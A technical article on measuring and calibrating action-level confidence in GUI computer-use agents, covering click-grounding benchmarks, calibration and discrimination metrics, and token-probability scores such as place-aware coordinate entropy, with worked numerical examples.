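# Calibration of action-level confidence in computer-use agents

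## What confidence in an action means and how it is measured

A computer-use agent, or GUI agent, is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface, usually by reading screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Action-level confidence is a score meant to indicate how likely one proposed action is to be correct. People who deploy agents want such a score because mistakes on a live computer can be permanent. Li, Wu and Meng point out in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) that retrying does not restore a deleted file or undo a payment. With a trustworthy score, the software around the agent could carry out the actions that are likely to be correct and hold the doubtful ones for a person or a stronger model.

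An agent's confidence score is useful only if it tracks how often its actions are correct. An agent can report 0.95 confidence on every click and still get a third of them wrong. Checking this requires a definition of a correct action, a set of actions labelled by that definition, and statistics that compare the scores with the labels.

### From a screenshot to a click

Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, formally describe how an agent acts. At each step, the agent receives the user's instruction, an observation (normally the pixels of the screen) and perhaps a record of what it has done so far. It returns an action, which has a type, such as click, move or type, and parameters, which for pointer actions are usually a position (x, y).

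To save a drawing as a PDF, an agent has to decide what to do next, such as opening the export menu, and find that menu on the screen. Researchers call the second task grounding, which means turning an instruction such as "open the export menu" into a position on the screen. Some agents use one model for both tasks. Others pair a planner, which writes the short instruction, with a grounding model, which only locates the target on the screen. Xie and colleagues tested such pairs with GPT-4o as the planner.

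The split between planning and grounding limits what a confidence score can mean. A grounding score of 0.95 is about the chance that the pointer lands on the export menu, not whether opening that menu was a good idea. If the planner picks the right step 80% of the time and the grounding model hits the target in 95% of those cases, 76% of clicks are both the right step and on target. Most published measurements and the four standard test sets concern the grounding of a single click. Typed text, menu choices and whole tasks need their own definitions of success.

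According to *SafeGround* (2026), most grounding methods treat the position as text: the model writes the digits of x and y the same way it writes words. The models in *GroundCascade*, by Phoulady and Phoulady (2026), use a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, and software converts the grid position to pixels. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, one grid unit covers almost four pixels. *SafeGround* also observes that most grounding methods attach no estimate of uncertainty to the point they output. Their confidence scores therefore have to come from somewhere else.

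### What counts as a correct click

A click is correct when it lands inside the target's box, the rectangle that annotators drew round the element in question. In symbols, with B for the box:

y = 1 if the predicted point lies in B, and y = 0 otherwise

Research groups score answers in slightly different ways. Phoulady and Phoulady count the border of the target box as inside and an unreadable answer as an error. When a model returns a box instead of a point, *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the centre of that box. When an instruction refers to something that is not on the screen, *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) counts only abstention as correct. It counts abstention on any other instruction as an error.

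The rule is strict about the edge of the box and indifferent to everything beyond it. A click one pixel outside a button and a click in the opposite corner of the screen both get y = 0, although the near miss may do nothing and the far one may hit an unrelated control. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, therefore also measure how far off a click is, relative to the size of the target:

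d = (distance from the click to the centre of the box) / √(width × height)

For a button 40 pixels wide and 10 high, a click 30 pixels from the centre has d = 1.5 and a click 1,000 pixels away has d = 50. The area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE) measures how well a confidence score orders the misses by this distance, with lower values better. Kumar and colleagues compared many scores on 16 combinations of open model and test set. In 14 of them, the score that best separated hits from misses was not the one that best ordered the misses by distance. Distance does not account for a miss's consequences, because a click that narrowly misses "Cancel" can land on "Delete".

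### The four test sets

ScreenSpot-v2 contains 1,272 instructions for consumer interfaces on phones, websites and desktop computers. It is a corrected version of ScreenSpot, whose ambiguous and incorrect labels annotators fixed by hand, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). Such corrections matter more for measuring confidence than for measuring accuracy. A wrong label marks a good model's correct answer as an error and also makes its justified high confidence look like overconfidence. On an easy test set, such cases can make up a substantial share of all the errors.

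ScreenSpot-Pro covers professional software. Its 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, come from 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, and from everyday use of Windows, macOS and Linux. Li, Meng and colleagues recruited people with at least five years' experience of each program, who captured screenshots during their normal work and marked the targets as they went. At least two annotators then reviewed every item. The targets occupy 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 2.01% in the original ScreenSpot. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, those areas equal squares about 38 and 204 pixels on a side. Most of the screenshots are larger than that, because the collectors preferred high-resolution monitors and switched display scaling off. Xie and colleagues object that such extreme resolutions are rare in ordinary computing and artificially inflate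 the difficulty.

Their own alternative, OSWorld-G, has 564 items built on screenshots at ordinary resolutions, taken from earlier agents' attempts at OSWorld, a collection of complete computer tasks. Some items need fine control, such as placing the cursor between a particular word and the number next to it. In 54 of them the target does not exist, as when the instruction asks for Firefox but the screen has no Firefox icon. Every item also has a second, refined instruction that describes what to look for, so the model needs no knowledge of the program. The test comes close to measuring grounding alone when it uses these refined instructions, since a miss under the original wording may mean that the model did not know what the icon was for.

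Results are harder to compare because groups treat the 54 items with missing targets differently. Phoulady and Phoulady leave them out and score 510 items, while other groups keep all 564. A model that never abstains can score at most 90.4% on the full set. These 54 items are valuable for studying confidence because any click is wrong, so a good confidence score should be low.

UI-Vision covers desktop software too. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) describes its three tasks as finding elements, finding regions of the layout, and predicting actions. Confidence studies use the element task, which has 5,479 instructions. About a third name the element (basic), a third describe what it does (functional), and a third describe where it is relative to other things (spatial). The overall score is the unweighted average of the three groups' scores, whereas the ScreenSpot-Pro leaderboard pools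 all instructions.

### How accurate clicks are in 2026

Published accuracy depends considerably on how many times the model is run on the screen. In a single-shot test, the model receives the whole screenshot once and predicts a location. A zooming system crops the area around the first prediction, enlarges it, runs the model again, and converts the new prediction back into screen coordinates. Phoulady and Phoulady measured both, along with a cascade that runs a second model when the full-screen and zoomed predictions differ by more than 1% of the screen's width or height.

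| Test set | Best single model, one look | Best single model with zoom | Cascade of models with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 73.69% | 82.67% | 85.33% |
| OSWorld-G, refined, 510 items | 84.90% | 86.08% | 88.43% |
| UI-Vision | 66.02% | 69.72% | 72.20% |

Zooming helps most where targets are smallest. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it corrected 184 full-screen misses but also turned 42 full-screen hits into misses. These new misses typically occurred because the crop had cut out the panel or toolbar that identified the target. A confidence score for a zooming agent has to apply to the agent's final click, because zooming may replace the click scored during the first look.

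The strongest general models now score higher in a single pass than these specialised systems do in several. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement (September 2026) reports 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro for that model without tools, compared with 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra in a separate run. When ScreenSpot-Pro appeared in 2025, the best model scored 18.9%. Strong models can also benefit from zooming. *MHVF* (2026), in a collection of published results, lists 87.9% for GPT-5.5 with a cropping procedure called GUI-Lens.

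On the other sets, *GroundAnything*, a much smaller model than the leading commercial ones, scores 95.60% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 81.21% on OSWorld-G. On all 564 OSWorld-G items, Wang and colleagues raised the open model Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 71.8% in a single pass to 79.3% with zooming and checking. The model abstained on none of the 54 impossible instructions in the single pass, and on only 14.8% of them with the full procedure. UI-Vision remains the hardest of the four sets, and *GUI-Lens* (2026) reports 68.64% on it with GPT-5.5.

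Small differences between papers' results mean little, because prompts and answer formats can also change the score. Phoulady and Phoulady ran the same version of Qwen3.6-27B on UI-Vision with two sets of prompts and answer formats, and got 66.02% with one and 58.65% with the other.

Much of the evidence on confidence comes from weaker models than these. The broadest comparison, by Kumar and colleagues, used four open models and three commercial ones, all in single-shot mode:

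| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3% | 27.4% | 34.1% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.7% | 44.7% | 53.5% | 28.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 87.8% | 40.7% | 51.3% | 21.4% |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.5% | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0% | 36.7% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2% | 34.1% | 36.3% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7% | 31.3% | 31.1% | 44.4% |

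The figures of about 45% for two commercial models on consumer screens look oddly low beside 88.3% for a small open model, and answer formats or image handling probably explain part of the gap. A more general difficulty is that these models make many errors, while the newest ones make few. A model with 92.7% accuracy gets about 115 of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro clicks wrong. Those errors may have different causes from the hundreds an older model makes, and they are a small sample for measuring how well a confidence score identifies errors.

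### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

Two properties of a confidence score need separate names. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, so that actions given 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write it as a condition on the score c and the outcome y:

P(y = 1 | c = p) = p, for every value p that the score takes

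Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct actions above incorrect ones, regardless of the score's numerical level. A score can discriminate well without being a probability. Many useful scores are entropies or distances, which have no natural scale from 0 to 1.

A reliability diagram shows calibration by grouping actions into bins of similar confidence and plotting a point for each bin. The horizontal axis is the bin's average confidence, and the vertical axis is the share of its actions that were correct. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

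Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin. For n actions, with nₘ of them in bin m:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each action and its outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

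AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Writing c₊ for the confidence of the correct action and c₋ for that of the incorrect one:

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ × P(c₊ = c₋)

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kumar and colleagues use risk scores to detect incorrect clicks, with higher scores meaning a click is more likely to be wrong. Reversing both the score and the target, so that high scores predict correct clicks, gives the same value.

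For someone running an agent, the most direct measure is accuracy at a given coverage. This belongs to selective execution, which means carrying out only the actions whose confidence passes a threshold and withholding or handing over the rest. Coverage is the share of actions that pass, and the accuracy in question is the accuracy of those actions:

coverage(t) = (number of actions with c ≥ t) / n

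accuracy(t) = (number of correct actions with c ≥ t) / (number of actions with c ≥ t)

Varying the threshold t traces a curve of accuracy against coverage. The area under this curve, AUARC, is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. AURC is the same average for the error rate, so lower is better. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) divides the gain from withholding low-confidence actions by the gain that a perfect ranking would bring.

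### One hundred clicks

Suppose an agent makes 100 clicks. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.60, and 20 are right. Overall accuracy is 65%.

In the high-confidence group accuracy is 0.75, a gap of 0.20. In the low-confidence group it is 0.50, a gap of 0.10. Both points lie below the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Weighting the gaps by group size gives the calibration error:

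ECE = 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.16

For AUROC, pair each of the 65 correct clicks with each of the 35 incorrect ones, which makes 2,275 pairs. In 45 × 20 = 900 pairs the correct click has the higher score. In 45 × 15 + 20 × 20 = 1,075 pairs the scores tie. In the remaining 300 the incorrect click has the higher score. So:

AUROC = (900 + ½ × 1,075) / 2,275 ≈ 0.63

If the agent instead gave every click a confidence of 0.65, calibration would be perfect and ECE would be zero, because 65% of the clicks are right. But these scores would not help decide which clicks to hold back, and AUROC would be 0.5. Lin and colleagues note more generally that a score that always equals the average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

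A third possibility keeps the agent's two groups and corrects the labels, so that 0.95 becomes 0.75 and 0.60 becomes 0.50.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Accuracy at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own: 0.95 or 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.241 | 75% |
| Constant 0.65 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 | 65% on average |
| Corrected: 0.75 or 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.213 | 75% |

Rescaling an agent's confidence scores to match how often its actions are correct can fully correct their calibration. But if the rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, it cannot raise AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank correct actions above incorrect ones.

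In the Brier column, the uninformative constant beats the agent's own score, even though the agent's score contains information. In its standard decomposition, the Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the agent's own score, that is 0.028 − 0.015 + 0.2275 = 0.2405, so the penalty for overconfidence is larger than the credit for separating cases. Anyone choosing a score by Brier alone would pick the constant and lose the ability to raise accuracy from 65% to 75% by withholding 40 clicks.

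ECE depends on how confidence values are grouped into bins. Suppose an agent makes 50 clicks with confidence 0.95 and 50 with confidence 0.65, and 40 in each group are right. With ten bins of equal width, the groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, so ECE is 0.15. With two bins, the groups fall into the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so ECE is zero for the same clicks. Comparing ECE figures from papers that use different bins therefore takes some care.

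Expected calibration error (ECE) is also not comparable across test sets of different difficulty. POINTS-GUI-G-8B is right 95.5% of the time on ScreenSpot-v2 and 58.3% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro. If it always reported a confidence of 0.95, its ECE would be almost zero on the first and about 0.37 on the second. AUARC also depends on accuracy. Even a perfect ranking gives about 0.93 for an agent that is right 65% of the time and about 0.72 for one that is right 35% of the time. AUROC's maximum does not depend on accuracy, so it is the better choice for comparing scores across models.

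A published ECE may describe recalibrated scores rather than raw ones. Kumar and colleagues first convert each score to a probability with isotonic regression, which fits a never-decreasing curve from score to observed accuracy. They fit the curve on a fifth of the clicks and test it on the rest. Their ECE therefore measures how well a score can be calibrated with labelled examples from the same test set, a more favourable situation than using an agent on software for which nobody has collected labels.

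### Where a confidence score can come from

Token probabilities are the probabilities a model gives to each piece of text it outputs, including the digits of a click position. Coordinate entropy uses them to measure how widely the model spreads its probability over alternative digits. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to predict whether its output is correct. Verbalised confidence is a value the model states in its output, either because the prompt asks for one or because its developers trained it to add one to each click. Sampling means asking for the same click several times and measuring how far the answers scatter. A critic is a separate check on the proposed click. For example, Wang and colleagues draw a red circle at the point, ask the model whether the circle lies on the right element, and use the probability of "yes" as the score.

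The scores a user can compute depend on their access to the model. Kumar and colleagues compared 27 scores on open models but only eight on commercial ones, because the commercial services in their study did not expose token probabilities or internal activity.

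## Reading confidence from the token probabilities of a click

While a model writes a click position, it computes a probability for every digit that could come next. Software can save these probabilities as the model runs, so a confidence score built from them needs no extra training or second run. The evidence on such scores covers single clicks, nearly all of them from ScreenSpot-Pro and ScreenSpot-v2.

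### How a position becomes digits with probabilities

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Greedy decoding, the usual method for clicks, takes the most probable token, adds it to the text and moves on to the next step.

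Suppose an agent clicks at x = 502 and y = 318 on a grid that runs from 0 to 999 in each direction. If every digit is a separate token, the model takes six steps to write the six digits, with a new probability distribution at each step. Each distribution depends on the digits before it. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) gives the resulting rule: the probability of a complete number is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each conditional on the earlier ones. With made-up values for x:

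P(502) = P(5) × P(0 after 5) × P(2 after 50) = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.168

The partial products also give the probability that x lies within a range. The first factor, 0.8, is the probability that x lies between 500 and 599, and the product of the first two, 0.56, is the probability that it lies between 500 and 509. This works because, as *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) notes, fixed-length numbers that begin with the most significant digit stay in numerical order. A click on a wide button can therefore be almost certain to hit even when its exact position has a low probability, because the neighbouring positions are also on the button.

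For the open model Qwen3-VL, *CutVerse* (2026) gives this formula for converting the grid position to pixels, with the result rounded down:

pixel = grid position × screen width / 999

On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, an x-coordinate of 502 becomes pixel 1,929. Changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click 384 pixels, compared with 38 for the tens digit and 4 for the units digit.

Other models write positions differently. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 gives each digit its own token, a convention already in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), while MiniMax-M3.1-Flash puts up to three digits in one token. The coordinate scale also varies. *LookAnything* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL uses pixel coordinates in the input image, so the same relative position gets different digits at different resolutions, whereas Qwen3-VL uses a fixed scale.

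### Scores built from the probabilities

For a response of T tokens, the simplest score averages the probability of the most likely token at each step:

mean token probability = (1/T) × Σₜ maxᵥ pₜ(v)

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UI-Zoomer*, use the geometric mean of the chosen tokens' probabilities, which falls more sharply when a single token is improbable:

geometric mean = exp((1/T) × Σₜ log pₜ)

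Sequence probability, which Kumar and colleagues include in their comparison, adds up the log-probabilities without dividing by length.

All three scores ignore how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. Shannon entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) × log p(v)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is 2.30 when ten digits are equally likely. Averaging over every token in the response gives whole-response entropy. Averaging over only the n tokens that are digits of the position gives coordinate entropy:

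whole-response entropy = (1/T) × Σₜ H(pₜ)

coordinate entropy = (1/n) × Σ H(pₜ), over the digit tokens only

High entropy means low confidence, so researchers reverse its sign when they use it as a confidence score.

Another measure is the top-two gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest logits at a digit. Two invented distributions for one digit show that the measures can disagree. In A, two digits have a probability of 0.5 each, while in B, one digit has 0.5 and five others have 0.1 each.

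| Distribution | Top probability | Top-two gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.61 | 1.50 |

The top probability is the same for A and B. B looks more certain when measured by the gap between the top two probabilities, because no other digit is nearly as likely as its most likely one, but A looks more certain when measured by entropy, because only two digits are possible.

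### The Peak Sharpness Score

Li and colleagues use the top-two gap as their version of the Peak Sharpness Score, but the original score uses a different formula. In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) based the score on the order of digits. If a model writes 6, then 5 and 7 should have higher logits than 1 or 9, because they are closer on the screen. In anomalous cases the logits do not follow this order, which Tao and colleagues take as a sign of confusion.

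Let v₀ to v₉ be the logits of the ten digits, with the highest logit m at digit k. For a peak between 1 and 8, the score multiplies the peak by a weighted average of the slopes on either side:

PSS = 4.5 × m × [k × |left slope| + (9 − k) × |right slope|] / 9

The left slope is the average change per digit from 0 up to k, and the right slope is the average change from k to 9. An average slope depends only on its two end points, however, so all the digits in between cancel:

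PSS = m × [m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2]

The score therefore depends on three of the ten logits. It cannot detect another high logit at digit 2 when the peak is at 6. It also cannot test whether the logits rise smoothly, which it was designed to do.

In practice the score separates some errors from correct clicks. Tao and colleagues measured it on the original ScreenSpot test set:

| Model | Correct clicks | Near misses | Other misses |
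|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The standard deviations are between 0.24 and 0.33, so the groups overlap heavily. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the score is nearly useless. The difference between correct clicks and near misses was not statistically significant, which is a problem for any such score because near misses are common. For ShowUI-2B, 75.9% of clicks hit the target, and another 8.6% missed it by a relative distance of no more than 0.05.

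Tao and colleagues applied their score only to what they call key tokens, such as the 7 in 0.71, because these digits largely determine where the click lands. The later coordinate scores are based on the same two ideas, leaving out the text around the numbers and giving the leading digits more importance.

### Why an average over the whole response dilutes the signal

Besides the digits of the click's coordinates, an agent's response may include reasoning, the name of the action, brackets and commas. Most of the formatting is predictable whether or not the click is right.

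Suppose a response has 40 tokens, of which six are digits that determine the click and 34 are formatting with an average probability of 0.99. The mean token probability is 0.98 if the digits average 0.95 and 0.93 if they average 0.60, so a drop of 0.35 in the digits' average lowers the overall mean by only 0.05.

Token probabilities also cluster at high values in real agents. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Li and colleagues measured a mean token probability of 0.939 for MAI-UI-8B, which hit 49.4% of its targets, and 0.833 for EvoCUA-8B, which hit 35.2%. The gap between token probability and hit rate nearly disappears on the consumer screens of ScreenSpot-v2.

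A result from Tang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their system draws eight answers for each screenshot and zooms in when the sum of their average geometric mean and a measure of their overlap is low. UI-Venus-7B, an open grounding model, scored 50.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro without zooming and 61.8% with the full system. When Tang and colleagues used the geometric mean alone, with a threshold of 0.6, accuracy was only 50.2%. Presumably few answers fell below 0.6 and triggered a zoom, although half of the model's clicks without zooming were wrong. The geometric mean did rise with accuracy overall, so it was somewhat informative, but its values were concentrated in a narrow range.

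The effect of dilution on ranking is less uniform. Li and colleagues computed each agent's mean token probability over the whole response and over the digits alone. Restricting it to the digits raised AUROC from 0.764 to 0.837 for EvoCUA-8B and from 0.816 to 0.850 for UGround-V1-7B, but only from 0.723 to 0.728 for MAI-UI-8B. With entropy, the restriction slightly lowered MAI-UI-8B's AUROC, from 0.769 to 0.759. The text around this agent's digits evidently has some predictive value, possibly because high entropy in the text before the digits reflects uncertainty about which element to click.

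### Why the hundreds digit matters more

Coordinate entropy removes the surrounding text but gives all digits equal weight. Whether a digit matters depends on the size of the target. An average ScreenSpot-Pro target, if it has the same proportions as the screen, spans about 26 of the 1,000 grid units in each direction. A click that starts at its centre can move 13 units before it leaves the target:

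- An error in the units digit moves the click by at most 9 units, so it stays inside.
- An error of one in the tens digit moves it by 10 units and just stays inside, while an error of two misses.
- Any error in the hundreds digit misses by a wide margin.

The larger targets in the original ScreenSpot span about 142 units in each direction, so even the tens digit of a coordinate can be off by seven without causing a miss.

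High entropy in the units digit of a click coordinate is often harmless, because it may mean only that the target is large enough for many positions to be equally good. High entropy in the hundreds digit usually means that the model gives substantial probability to different parts of the screen.

### Deriving Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy

Li and colleagues turn this asymmetry into a score called Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy (PACE). An error of one in a digit with place value v moves the click by v units, where v is 100, 10 or 1. If entropy H serves as a rough measure of how likely such an error is, the expected displacement from that digit is about v × H. Adding up the digits of both coordinates and dividing by the sum of the place values gives a weighted average entropy, and a minus sign turns it into a confidence score:

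PACE = −Σⱼ vⱼ × H(pⱼ) / Σⱼ vⱼ

For three digits, the weights are 100/111, 10/111 and 1/111, or about 90%, 9% and 1%. A more general version raises each place value to a power α. Setting α = 0 weights the digits equally, which gives ordinary coordinate entropy, and setting α = 1 gives the formula above.

Li and colleagues call the derivation a heuristic because entropy is not a distance. An even split between the digits 5 and 6 has the same entropy as an even split between 5 and 9, although the second pair is four times as far apart. Near round numbers, PACE can also give a low score to a very safe click. If a model puts half its probability on 499 and half on 501, the candidates are only two units apart, but the hundreds digit is split evenly between 4 and 5, so PACE is about −0.62 for that coordinate.

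### Two clicks in Stata

Li and colleagues illustrate the method with two clicks that EvoCUA-8B made in Stata, a statistics program. They give the entropies of the hundreds and units digits and the average over all digits. For a three-digit number, the entropy of the tens digit is three times the average minus the other two entropies. This gives 3 × 1.41 − 0.19 − 2.29 = 1.75 for the correct click and 3 × 0.92 − 2.06 − 0.27 = 0.43 for the wrong one.

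| Click | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Equal weights | Place-value weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.19 | 1.75 | 2.29 | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Wrong | 2.06 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.90 |

The weighted values come from these sums:

correct click: (100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 1 × 2.29) / 111 = 0.35

wrong click: (100 × 2.06 + 10 × 0.43 + 1 × 0.27) / 111 = 1.90

When all digits have equal weight, the correct click has higher entropy than the wrong one and so looks less trustworthy. The model spread probability almost evenly over the ten possible values of the correct click's units digit, but the resulting positions are so close together that the choice hardly mattered. Weighting the digits by place value gives the wrong click the higher entropy. When Li and colleagues had the model judge whether each click was correct, it gave "correct" a probability of 0.98 both times.

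### How well the scores rank clicks

Li and colleagues compared PACE with 12 other scores on three open agents. Every method scored the same greedy clicks, including the methods that need ten additional samples. These are the AUROCs on ScreenSpot-Pro for PACE and its most relevant competitors:

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability, whole response | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
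| Whole-response entropy | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| SafeGround entropy, ten samples | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| Top-two gap, digits only | 0.826 | 0.718 | 0.824 |
| Mean token probability, digits only | 0.837 | 0.728 | 0.850 |
| Coordinate entropy | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

PACE beats the strongest competitor by 0.020, 0.021 and 0.050, excluding coordinate entropy, which is PACE with equal weights. Most of the improvement comes from reading only the digits for EvoCUA-8B, and from the place-value weights for MAI-UI-8B.

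Li and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to test whether the weights help. They resampled the clicks with replacement 2,000 times and recomputed the difference between PACE and coordinate entropy each time.

| Agent | Gain on ScreenSpot-Pro (95% interval) | Gain on ScreenSpot-v2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | +0.010 (−0.007 to +0.026) | +0.065 (+0.018 to +0.111) |
| MAI-UI-8B | +0.031 (+0.009 to +0.052) | +0.015 (−0.041 to +0.070) |
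| UGround-V1-7B | +0.025 (+0.013 to +0.037) | +0.054 (+0.027 to +0.080) |

All six gains are positive, and four of the intervals exclude zero. EvoCUA-8B's gain on professional software could be chance.

Across eight agents, the average gain was 0.019 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.066 on ScreenSpot-v2. Target size probably explains the difference. Targets on consumer screens are so large that the lower digits seldom matter, so weighting all digits equally adds noise. Even on ScreenSpot-v2, MAI-UI-8B's AUROC rose only from 0.580 to 0.596, not far above chance. That agent is right 94.5% of the time on those screens, and PACE identifies few of its errors.

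The main results also include only clicks whose two coordinates each had exactly three digit tokens. Unless a model pads small numbers with zeros, this rule excludes every click in the top or left tenth of the screen, where many programs have their menus and toolbars. The selected clicks seem to be easier than the full test set. Li and colleagues list 0.879 as the AUARC that a perfect ranking would give EvoCUA-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 55% for these clicks, compared with the 35.2% they report for the agent elsewhere in the paper.

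### What each digit contributes

When Li and colleagues scored clicks by the entropy of a single coordinate digit, the average AUROC across agents was 0.65 for the units digit, 0.77 for the tens and 0.82 for the hundreds. This order is expected, because changing a digit with a higher place value moves the click farther.

PACE gives the hundreds digit 90% of the weight. Using that digit alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.847 for the three main agents, compared with 0.851 for PACE. The exact weights made little difference. When Li and colleagues fitted them to the data, they got 71% for the hundreds, 28% for the tens and 1% for the units, and the AUROC was also 0.851. Any exponent α between 0.3 and 2.0 gave a mean result within 0.01 of the best. The order of the weights does matter, since assigning them to the wrong digits lowered AUROC by more than four points.

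The lower digits become useful once the click is in roughly the right place. Among 619 of EvoCUA-8B's clicks that shared the target's hundreds digits, Li and colleagues found that entropy in the hundreds digit had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.812 for the tens and 0.801 for the units. The tens digit was the best single predictor in 11 of the 14 combinations of agent and test set that they examined this way.

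PACE is correspondingly better at finding large errors than small ones:

| Agent | Misses under 50 pixels: PACE | Misses under 50 pixels: coordinate entropy | Misses of 150 pixels or more: PACE | Misses of 150 pixels or more: coordinate entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 0.789 | 0.832 | 0.920 | 0.858 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 0.706 | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.811 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 0.779 | 0.802 | 0.950 | 0.900 |

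For near misses, equal weights do better on two of the three agents. This fits the earlier finding of Tao and colleagues that near misses look much like correct clicks. In both cases, the model has found the right area and is nearly certain of the leading digits of the coordinates. An operator who worries mainly about clicks on a distant, wrong control would prefer PACE. Equal weights may be safer where small adjacent buttons do very different things.

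### Does number formatting confound token probabilities?

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, reject token probabilities as a basis for confidence, arguing that they are "easily confounded by coordinate tokenization or numeric formatting". Their own system, HyperClick, outputs a confidence estimate as part of its answer. They offer no experiment that isolates the formatting problem, but it is plausible.

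The format of a click's coordinates can change the confidence score even if the model's information about the target stays the same. The same horizontal position can be written as 502 on a grid, 1929 in pixels or 0.502 as a fraction. The grid version has three digits with up to ten options each. In the pixel version, the first digit is very unlikely to be anything but 1, 2 or 3 on a screen 3,840 pixels wide. If the model writes 502 as a single token, that token has up to a thousand options and its entropy can reach 6.9 nats, compared with 2.3 for a single digit.

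Coordinate-only scores partly address this objection because they exclude brackets, field names and reasoning, so variation in that text no longer affects the average directly. They still depend on how each number is split into tokens and what scale it uses. PACE depends on these more than the simpler scores do, because its weights are based on a particular meaning for each digit.

The results that Li and colleagues report for other formats support Zhang and colleagues on this point:

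| Format | Agent | Change in AUROC from place-value weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels at varying resolutions | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −0.012 on ScreenSpot-Pro, −0.025 on ScreenSpot-v2 |
| Short coordinates | Magma-8B | −0.005 and −0.010 |
| Fractions from 0 to 1 | Aguvis-7B | −0.006 and +0.018 |
| Four-digit positions on one screen size | UI-TARS-1.5 | +0.020 on AndroidControl |
| Several digits in one token | CogAgent-9B | The weights cannot be applied |

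The four-digit case covers 4,916 clicks from AndroidControl, a collection of phone tasks, on a screen of 924 by 2,100 pixels. The screen's dimensions nearly fix the thousands digit, but standard place-value weights give that digit 90% of the total weight. Leaving it out raised the gain from 0.020 to 0.061, so a user who applied PACE without checking the format would have lost two thirds of the benefit.

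Token probabilities can still be useful despite the effects of formatting. Kumar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which writes actual pixel coordinates, on ScreenSpot-Pro and found an AUROC of 0.873 for plain sequence probability. The best of all 27 scores reached 0.883. Within one model and one format, formatting affects all clicks in much the same way, so it may leave their ranking by confidence largely intact.

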